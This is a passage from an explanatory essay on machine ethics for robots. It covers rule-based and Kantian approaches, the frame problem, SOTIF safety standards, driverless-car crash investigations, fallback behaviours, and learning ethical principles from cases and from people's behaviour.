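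A robot that only brings people the drinks they ask for in a private house has just as narrow a job. Yet the person asking may be a child who wants whisky, a guest who has to drive home, or a woman with diabetes who would like a lemonade on her birthday. A sensible host would treat each request differently, and a designer could add exceptions for a long time without covering every case. To escape McDowell's objection, the robot therefore needs both a narrow job and a setting in which few circumstances change what it should do, as with Hart's rule against killing. Designers can sometimes arrange this, for instance by having the robot serve only water.

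### Whose ethics?

Even if ethics can be put into rules, people disagree about which rules are right. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that guaranteeing ethical behaviour in robots would require relative consensus on the best ethical system. Philosophers have sought that consensus for more than two thousand years without success. The essay adds that faster computers would not help, because people disagree about how to value outcomes, not just about what the outcomes will be.

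In the essay's example, a child asks a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. A simple rule against involuntary pain, death and bodily alteration seems to permit it. But the robot may have information about the risks of a diet high in fat and sugar, and about the risks to children of a diet too low in fat. It may matter whether the child has eaten dinner or is terribly sad. If he starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to stop him and how much force to use. Parents disagree about most of these questions.

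Allen replies that philosophers' attention to hard cases gives a misleading impression. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train, and that anyone we harm has at least some moral claim against us. Partial agreement is useful for what he and Wallach wanted to do, which was to improve machines that were already being built, most of which had no means of taking into account the harm they did.

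This is a good answer to the demand for a guarantee. Nurses don't have to settle the dispute between Kant and the utilitarians before they start work, and a robot that reliably avoids what almost everyone condemns is better than one that does not. But Allen concedes there is "lots of room for disagreement" about what counts as harm and when it is acceptable to cause it, and a specification has to state both. Everyone may agree that the care robot must not harm the woman, even though her daughter thinks leaving her on the floor is harmful and her doctor thinks overruling her is.

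Agreement on ordinary cases also does not determine what a robot should do in other cases. Two rules that give the same verdict on every case people have discussed can still differ on the next one. A utilitarian and a Kantian both condemn the stabbing, but for different reasons, and a robot programmed with either reason will apply it in many situations that don't involve trains. Engineers can therefore rely on widespread agreement to exclude clearly wrong actions, but someone has to choose what the robot should do in the remaining cases, and it would be misleading to present that choice as what everyone already believes.

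### Kant's test in formal logic

Some philosophers hope to derive duties from a single test instead of listing them. Immanuel Kant proposed that people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim states an action and its purpose, as in "I will make a false promise in order to get money". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns this test into a formal logic. This is attractive for machine ethics because prohibitions on lying or killing have to be derived from the logic rather than written into it as rules.

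On Olson's interpretation, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with the same purpose acted that way. The test has three steps:

1. Suppose that the agent wills a world in which everyone who has the purpose performs the action.
2. Suppose that the agent also wills to act on the maxim in that world.
3. Check whether these two suppositions lead to a contradiction. If they do, acting on the maxim is impermissible.

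Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, nobody would believe a promise to repay, and Karli's promise would not get her the money. But when she acts on her maxim, she relies on the promise to get it. She therefore wills both that the promise works and that it doesn't.

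Olson proves three verdicts in this way, each with the help of facts that a person has to supply.

| Maxim | Facts supplied | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to repay, to get travel money | Someone else also wants travel money. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. | The promise both is and is not a means of getting money |
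| Murder a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it | Someone else wants the job ahead of Karli. Murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. | The murder both does and does not secure the job |
| Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody stays alive without help from someone else. | Karli both is and is not alive |

None of these facts is itself a moral rule. Olson also expects the logic to distinguish a murderer with a knife from a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life, because it evaluates purposes as well as actions. A plain rule against causing harm would forbid both unless someone added an exception. However, Olson does not give a formal proof for the surgeon case.

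The conclusions depend heavily on the assumed facts, some of which are too strong. For example, if people believe promises only where nobody makes false ones, a single liar would make every promise worthless, even in the actual world. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic will need concepts such as "few" and "most".

The test can also forbid harmless things. Suppose a hospital robot takes the back lift because it is usually empty. If everyone who wanted an empty lift took the back one, it would be crowded, so the maxim fails for the same reason as Karli's promise. Philosophers have long raised cases like this against Kant's test. An obvious remedy is to describe the maxim differently, for example as "take whichever lift is least busy", but then somebody has to decide which description is right.

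The logic takes a maxim as input and assumes that someone has described it properly, which Olson calls a sincere limitation. Murdering Jan could also be accurately described as destroying a collection of cells, and under that description the maxim might pass. Olson reports that some philosophers think choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. The care robot's engineers would have to decide whether a robot that drives away from the kitchen is respecting the woman's wish or abandoning an injured person.

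The duty to help raises another difficulty. Olson derives from the third proof that Karli must help some agent or other. Kantians call this an imperfect duty because it requires people to help sometimes and to some extent, without fixing whom or when. A robot that helped a neighbour last week and leaves the woman on the floor today has therefore complied with the formula, even though the formula is a plausible account of what people owe one another in general.

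## What happens in a situation nobody anticipated?

Kant's test takes a maxim as input, a consequence engine takes a simulated scene, and ALMI's rules take values such as `userResponsive`. In each case, someone has decided in advance which kinds of fact can matter. A robot working in people's homes will eventually meet a situation for which that decision was wrong. A situation is unanticipated here if the designers neither listed it nor wrote a general rule that handles it in a way they would accept.

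### Why nobody can list every case

Suppose engineers describe the woman's kitchen with thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether she is on the floor, whether she answers and whether the smoke alarm is sounding. These features can combine in 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, ways. Someone who judged one situation every second, day and night, would need 34 years to finish. Ten more features would multiply the number of situations by about a thousand.

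With general rules, nobody has to list every situation. A rule that the robot must call for help when the smoke alarm sounds covers half of the billion situations. But whoever writes the rule thinks about perhaps a dozen situations and accepts its result in more than 500 million. In some of those, the woman has only burnt her toast and doesn't need help.

The number of combinations makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because many never occur and many others differ only in ways that don't matter. A missing feature is harder to deal with. If none of the thirty features is about gas, no rule written in terms of them can make the robot respond to a gas leak.

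### The rowboat and the bomb

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, called one form of this difficulty the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. People can always think of another condition to add to such a list.

McCarthy (1980) illustrates the point in *Missionaries and Cannibals* with an old puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. An imagined listener proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. Told the intended solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

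The care robot's engineers have the same problem. They assume that the telephone works, which requires a charged battery, a working network, a number that is still correct and a person at the other end. Nobody could list every such condition, so K in the formula K, S ⊢ R is a short list used in place of the full one.

McCarthy's remedy, called circumscription, was to state the general fact with an open exception, such as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it." The program then assumes that nothing prevents the crossing, unless its other facts imply otherwise. If it is later given the fact that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

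Circumscription is close to how people reason, but it does not make the conclusion certain. McCarthy wrote that it seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles and only "a rule of conjecture" in life. He also doubted that probabilities would help. We settle on the normal reading of a situation before something like a sea monster occurs to us, so we have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

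The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. A program that reasons purely in logic cannot assume that a blue cup stays blue when the robot moves it, so a programmer has to state this, and do the same for every other action and fact. With 50 kinds of action and 200 kinds of fact, that could take 10,000 statements. Shakey coped because there were few facts to track in its bare rooms. Assuming that nothing changes unless the definition of the action mentions it would avoid most of these statements, but it can lead to false conclusions. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that a robot using this rule would carry a plate to the table and conclude that the turkey on the plate was still in the kitchen.

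Dennett uses three imaginary robots to explain the wider problem. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon.

- R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. It has the information that the bomb is on the wagon, but it has not worked out that the bomb will come too.
- R1D1 deduces the side effects of its actions before it moves. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes.
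- R2D1 sorts side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", and listing each of them, when its bomb explodes.

Only R1's failure resembles a missing domain assumption. R1D1 could have deduced everything it needed from the information it had, but not in time. Dennett adds that the problem would remain even if the robot had the correct probability of every effect of its actions, because it would still have to find the probability that concerned the bomb. So a complete and true K would not be enough for a robot that has to reason from it in the time available. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can respond to what is relevant in its context.

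Engineers who prove something about a robot at their desks have more time than R1D1, but they too have to notice that the bomb belongs in the model. Language models have learned a lot about everyday things like wagons and boats, which makes such oversights less likely but still possible.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose argument Wheeler discusses, blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations. A robot can avoid some deductions about the state of the world by looking again. R1 might have seen the bomb behind it if it had turned round in the doorway. But a robot can't look at everything, so it still needs a way to choose where to look.

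People make R1's mistake too. Dennett thinks we get by partly because we check our progress often and are surprised when something goes wrong. He suggests the modest goal of having a robot that makes midnight snacks be "surprised" to find the beer glass glued to the shelf, though even that requires the robot to have expected the glass to lift.

### Known and unknown hazards

Car makers cannot wait until the frame problem is solved, and they have a standard for managing what they have not foreseen. ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, an area called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a program that departs from its specification. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 covers incomplete requirements and the technical limits of the system,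 either of which may do no harm until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, occurs.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. The system works as intended on a straight road, but on a bend the radar can miss a slower car in the same lane, so the system may fail to brake. This can happen even though the radar isn't broken, and the slower car on the bend is the triggering condition.

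The standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes, according to whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the unknown and hazardous class as small as possible. Engineers define the conditions in which the car is meant to operate and look for triggering conditions within them. They then build test scenarios that vary factors such as weather, lighting and the behaviour of other drivers. When a test reveals a hazard like the one on the bend, the scenario becomes known, and they can fit a wider radar or keep the system off winding roads.

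Engineers cannot list the unknown hazards in their own designs, so the standard relies on statistics to address them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports that engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It also notes that the size of each class, known or unknown, is the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Removing a hundred rare hazards may therefore protect fewer people than removing one common hazard.

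Such testing takes a long time. If a system runs for *n* hours without a hazardous event, and events occur independently at a constant rate, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To be that confident that the rate is below one per million hours, they need about three million hours without an event. That would take one care robot, running continuously, about 342 years, or a thousand robots about four months.

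This approach is more honest than pretending to have a complete list, and makers of care robots could adopt most of it. It manages the risk of unanticipated situations but does not specify what the robot should do in one. Another limitation is that the standard deals with physical danger. A test driver can usually tell that a car has nearly hit somebody, but if a robot reveals a secret to the wrong daughter, the test records may not show that anything went wrong.

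### When most alarms are false

Even when designers have anticipated a situation, the robot may fail to recognise it and act wrongly. Génova and colleagues list recognition as the first difficulty for any programmed ethics, before predicting consequences and valuing them. In one of their examples, a robot that must protect people has to decide whether a shape moving in the shadows by the road is a person or an animal. Their other examples are deliberate deceptions, such as the decoy dummies armies use. A winter coat that has slipped off its hook in a kitchen can also mislead a camera.

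Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that the care robot's fall detector catches 99 per cent of falls and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nobody has fallen. Suppose also that there is one fall in every thousand checks. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Checks | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has fallen | 100 | 99 | 1 |
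| Nobody has fallen | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, about 9 per cent, even though the detector is not a bad one. It catches nearly all the falls, but falls are so rare that false alarms from a small fraction of the ordinary checks outnumber them.

ALMI's rule R3 begins "when `HumanOnFloor`", which presumably means "when a person is on the floor". But the detector's output triggers the rule, and with these figures that output is wrong ten times out of eleven. If the robot mistakes the woman in her armchair for someone who has fallen, little harm follows, because it asks whether she is okay and she tells it not to call. If it mistakes a coat for a fallen person, nobody answers, and the robot must call emergency support, because the repaired version of R3 bars a call only when the person responds and does not assent. This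 exception protects an unconscious woman, but it also removes the only check on this kind of false alarm.

The engineers could make the detector stricter, but then it would miss more falls. They could also add a second test. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first, about 91 per cent of the alarms that passed both tests would be correct, and the robot would miss two falls in a hundred instead of one. A second picture from the same place would not be independent, because the coat would look like a person again, but the robot might get an independent result by driving round to the other side of the coat.

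Someone also has to decide how sure the robot must be before it calls. If there is one correct alarm for every ten false ones, calling every time is worthwhile only if leaving a fallen woman without help is at least ten times as bad as calling an ambulance for nothing. Most people would probably say it is far worse than that, but they would probably reconsider if false alarms led the ambulance service to stop responding to the robot. R3 doesn't specify how much worse it is, so whoever sets the detector's threshold has to decide.

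The robot can also make mistakes in recognizing consent, for example by mishearing "no" as "yes". A better microphone could prevent that mistake, but it would not help if the woman said "yes" out of confusion.

### Three failures on the road

Driverless cars have the best-documented failures of this kind, because official investigators and the companies themselves have published detailed accounts. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the program computed in the last seconds. Its main steps were:

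| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

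The car's sensors had detected her in good time, and its system reported no faults. But each time the program changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

The domain assumption that people cross at crossings was false. A less obvious assumption, that an object keeps the same classification long enough to build up a record of its positions, was at least as harmful. The program did not need to know what the pedestrian was to avoid her, because a record of her last few positions would have shown that something was moving into the car's lane.

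The program registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 22 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop, even at the hardest braking the program allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the system was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would only make it less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

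A human operator sat behind the wheel to deal with such failures, but she was looking down at her phone, streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the technical findings of the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi had misidentified a frontal impact as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over to the kerb after a side impact instead of stopping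 where it was. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her. It also did not detect that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

These findings come from firms the company hired to examine the accident, but they are unflattering to the company. The failed assumption was that the road under and around the car was clear once the sensors no longer detected anybody there. Unlike the Uber car, this one had instructions for what to do after a collision, the kind of duty that Chisholm's paradox is about, but it followed the instructions for a different type of collision from the one that had occurred.

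Waymo's failure in the same city on 20 December 2025 was different, because the company had anticipated the basic situation. A substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote employees to confirm their choices, and with so many signals dark at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

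The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, gives a grimmer account, based on a March 2026 hearing. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

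The false assumption here was that only a few cars in the fleet would need help at the same time. In a hypothetical fleet of a thousand cars, if each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes one minute, 17 employees can just about keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs 200 employees. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

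The company had used the same procedure successfully in smaller power cuts, and its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. That record is weak evidence of how the cars will handle an event that affects every car in a district at once, because safety estimates based on miles driven are valid only if one car's trouble is independent of another's.

All three companies changed their software afterwards. Uber's program began keeping an object's history when its classification changed. Tom Krisher (2023) of the Associated Press reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still in similar cases. Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Each repair is sensible, but Dennett had described improving a system one mishap at a time as "a wager on the likelihood of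 patterns in future events", and the next mishap may not fit the pattern.

### Stopping, asking and staying within limits

Since nobody can foresee everything, engineers give robots fallback actions for situations the ordinary program can't handle well. The simplest is to stop. Stopping is usually right for a lawnmower or the hospital's linen cart, because these machines do little harm when they stand still.

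The Cruise and Waymo cars failed in opposite ways. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but it hurt the woman further with a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) says the manoeuvre was meant to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", the engineering term for a state in which a vehicle that cannot continue poses as little risk as possible. The Waymo cars did harm by staying where they were, and during the power cut the company told its fleet to pull over and park. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis stalling in an earthquake, flood or fire.

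The care robot may have no harmless way to stop either. Suppose it has lifted the woman halfway from the floor when she cries out. If it freezes, she hangs in its arms in pain. If it lowers her, it may move a broken hip, and if its motors lose power, it may drop her. The right fallback depends on what is wrong, and the robot has just failed to work that out. Still, choosing between holding still and lowering her slowly requires fewer distinctions than choosing among everything the robot can do, so engineers are more likely to get the fallback right than to get every case right.

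Asking a person can supply the judgement that the program lacks, but only when several conditions are met. There must be enough time, and Uber's operator got her alert only a fifth of a second before the impact. Somebody must be free to answer, and in San Francisco nobody was. The connection must also work, and Axios reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Most importantly, the robot must detect that it needs help. The Cruise car didn't request help in deciding whether to pull over, because it had classified the collision as one for which it already had instructions. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remote assistance team seems to have known about the dragging almost at once, but too late to prevent it.

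People are also bad at staying alert when they are rarely needed. The NTSB called the operator's inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A neighbour who receives ten false alarms from the care robot for each real fall will probably become complacent faster than the Uber operator did.

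The remaining fallback is to restrict the robot to certain places and conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, but other people can still behave unexpectedly there. Uber's car could drive itself only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened on such a route, on a dry road with street lighting, and within the speed limit.

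Conditions can also change around a robot that has not moved, as they did for the Waymo cars that were already on the streets when the lights went out. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that defining safety only for stated conditions is inadequate, because somebody, by default the vehicle itself, must also make sure that it does not operate outside them. The vehicle therefore has to detect when the conditions no longer hold and have somewhere safe to go. Limits work best where people control the area rather than just map it, so they suit the hospital, which can lock the linen cart's corridor, better than a public road, which nobody can lock.

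A fallback is thus part of the specification, with its own domain assumptions, and engineers have to test it like the rest. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that learn, treats recovery from failure as a separate requirement because physical actions usually cannot be undone. It suggests that engineers deliberately introduce faults and measure how often and how quickly a robot's fallback routines succeed.

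Such tests are better than a list of situations in one respect, because nobody has to foresee what causes a problem. Engineers could make 1,500 simulated cars request help in the same minute without having thought that a fire at a substation might cause this. They could cut the care robot's connection while it is lifting a dummy, or leave its emergency call unanswered, and then decide what it should do next, such as calling a neighbour or sounding an alarm that people can hear in the street.

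## Can a robot learn ethics from cases and from people's choices?

Fallbacks limit the harm a robot does when none of its rules apply. It would also help to have rules that cover more situations than handwritten ones can. People often agree about what someone should do in a particular case even if they can't state the rule behind their judgement, so a program might work out the rule from the cases. Other programs try to infer what people value from how they behave, without using such judgements.

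### From judged cases to a principle

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, start from duties like Ross's. Ross left it to judgement to decide between duties when they conflict, but the Andersons use machine learning to find a way to decide. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

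Three duties are involved: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist rates how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and says which option is right. MedEthEx learned from four cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept this.
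- A patient with a virus refuses a medicine that would only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept this too.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The worker should try again.
- A man refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed. The worker should try again.

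For each case, the program subtracts the ratings of the wrong option from those of the right one. In the antibiotic case, for example, accepting the refusal scores −2 on preventing harm and trying again scores +2, so the difference is −4.

| Case | Right option | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Symptom relief | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
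| Chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

No set of fixed positive weights gives all four verdicts, because two of them require incompatible weights. The antibiotic verdict requires three times the weight of autonomy to exceed four times the combined weight of the other two duties. The chemotherapy verdict requires the combined weight of those two duties to exceed the weight of autonomy.

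The Andersons therefore use inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, which presents a more general version of the program, explain the steps:

1. Swap the two options in each judged case to get an example of a wrong preference.
2. Start with a principle so general that it prefers every option to every other.
3. Raise the minimum differences that the principle requires until it accepts none of the wrong preferences.
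4. If this also excludes a right preference, add another clause to cover it, and repeat until the clauses cover every judged case.

MedEthEx learned four clauses. It prefers one option to another if the differences between them reach all the minimums in at least one row:

| Clause | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | any | −2 |
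| 4 | any | 3 | −2 |

Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or give up a large benefit.

### The medication robot

The Andersons then programmed a Nao robot to remind patients to take their medicine. According to their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, the robot can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient keeps refusing.

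In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) use numbers to describe one of the cases. A medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient doesn't want it at the prescribed time.

| Option | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Not notifying the overseer differs from notifying by 0, −2 and +4. This satisfies MedEthEx's first clause, which requires only that autonomy favour the option by at least 3. Notifying differs from not notifying by 0, +2 and −4, which satisfies none of the clauses, so the robot should not notify the overseer.

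The ratings change as time passes. The doctor tells the robot how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit it could cost the patient, and how many hours each would take. As the hours go by, the robot raises the ratings for notifying and lowers those for not notifying. Suppose that these ratings change steadily over eight hours, and that autonomy favours not notifying by only 2 because the refusal is not fully autonomous. MedEthEx's clauses then give these results:

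| Effect of missing the dose, after eight hours | When the robot notifies |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | After 2 hours |
| Some harm | After 4 hours |
| No harm, but a large benefit lost | After 6 hours |
| No harm, and a small benefit lost | Never |

This is a sensible pattern, and nobody had to write a separate rule for each medicine. However, the principle that Scientific American gives for the robot omits MedEthEx's condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous. It requires the robot to challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Taken literally, this principle would require the robot to report the religious patient whose refusal MedEthEx accepts.

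A later version of the robot chooses among six actions. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) has a table that rates each action on seven duties at a moment when a reminder is due. Three of the duties are rated 0 for every action.

| Action | Honouring commitments | Staying ready | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
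| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. Adding up the ratings would not have settled the choice, because reminding, charging and looking for a task all total −1. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report using the method in both a simulated and a real robot for elder care.

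### How good is the evidence?

MedEthEx's dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or isn't fully autonomous. The program learned from four of them and gave the answers ethicists accept in the other 14.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because 12 of the 14 follow from the judged cases without any machine learning. For example, if the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one that risks less. The principle had to go beyond the judged cases only in the other two, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm but bring no other benefit. In addition, the answers treated as right came only from one book on medical decisions and the project's own ethicist.

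Anderson and Anderson later tested principles for four areas: reminding patients about medicine, asking them to reconsider treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car from its driver. Five ethicists answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88 per cent) matched the program's. On each question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent, which is still good for a small test. But the ethicists judged written descriptions, so the test didn't show whether a robot could rate the duties correctly in a real situation. It might be very hard for a robot to tell whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

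### New combinations and new considerations

In Scientific American, the Andersons propose designing robots that can apply ethical principles to "new and unanticipated situations" as well as known cases. For example, a robot that can decide fairly who gets the television remote might also decide who gets to read a new book.

A learned principle applies to new combinations of the duties it was trained on, but it may give a bad answer, as one of GenEth's principles shows. The program learned from six cases when a car should take control from its driver. Under the resulting principle, an option is preferable if it does better by at least 1 at staying in the lane, preventing a collision, or preventing imminent harm to people.

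Suppose that a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control does better at staying in the lane, while leaving her alone does better at preventing harm. Each option satisfies a clause, so under the principle, each is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. This case would be a useful addition, but someone has to think of such cases before they can be added.

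A bigger problem arises when nobody has coded a relevant consideration. Suppose the medication robot's patient has visitors, and a spoken reminder would reveal that he has HIV. Privacy is not among the three duties, so the ratings are the same as if he were alone, and the robot reminds him in front of everyone.

GenEth lets an ethicist add missing considerations. If the ethicist enters two cases with identical ratings but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer rating scale. An ethicist who compared the patient alone with the patient among visitors would probably add privacy. This is an advantage over a fixed list, but it works only while an ethicist is entering cases. A robot in the patient's room has no ethicist's verdict to compare with its own, so nothing alerts it to the missing duty.

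### Inferring values from behaviour

Having ethicists judge cases takes time, and the woman in the house may not share their priorities. A robot could instead learn from her. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible.

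For instance, a care robot might offer every morning to carry a woman's tea to her armchair, and nine mornings out of ten she carries it herself. In a common model, people usually, but not always, choose what they value more, and the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference in value. The odds that she carries the tea herself are 9 to 1, so the robot infers that she values doing so more than having the robot carry it, by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units.

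The number doesn't show why. She may value her independence, or she may expect the robot to spill the tea. Both explanations fit all ten mornings, but they imply different actions once the robot has a steadier arm.

Stuart Russell, who also worked on guaranteed safe AI, and his colleagues developed a related approach called assistance games. The person and the robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but the robot starts out uncertain what these are. It treats what she says and does as evidence of her preferences, and its uncertainty can give it a reason to ask her about them.

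Suppose the woman has had a minor fall, and the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants her daughter told. Telling the daughter is worth 10 if the woman wants it and −20 if she doesn't. Asking the woman first subtracts 1, because it bothers her.

| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Tell the daughter at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Say nothing | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she wishes | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 |

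The robot asks, as a considerate person would, although nobody gave it a rule about asking. With these values, it stops asking once the probability exceeds 95 per cent, so a wrongly confident robot loses this protection. Uncertainty also helps only among the preferences the robot considers possible. If none of them includes privacy, the robot is in the same position as the one with the HIV medicine.

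People also often act against their own values. Suppose the woman has diabetes, wants to protect her eyesight, and eats biscuits most evenings. A program that assumes she chooses well will infer that biscuits matter more to her than her eyesight. Engineers can add a model of human weakness, but then they have to say which choices count as weakness. She could be someone who loves biscuits and chooses well or someone who values her health and gives in, and watching her for more evenings will not show which.

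Asking her may not settle the question either. At breakfast she tells the robot to lock the biscuits away, and at nine that evening she orders it to unlock them. Both are her choices, and many people would give more weight to the one she made calmly in advance. But that is a judgement about autonomy, much like the one MedEthEx's ethicist made about the man who refused surgery. The robot cannot learn this judgement from her behaviour alone, because it needs the judgement to interpret her behaviour.

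### Experts or the majority

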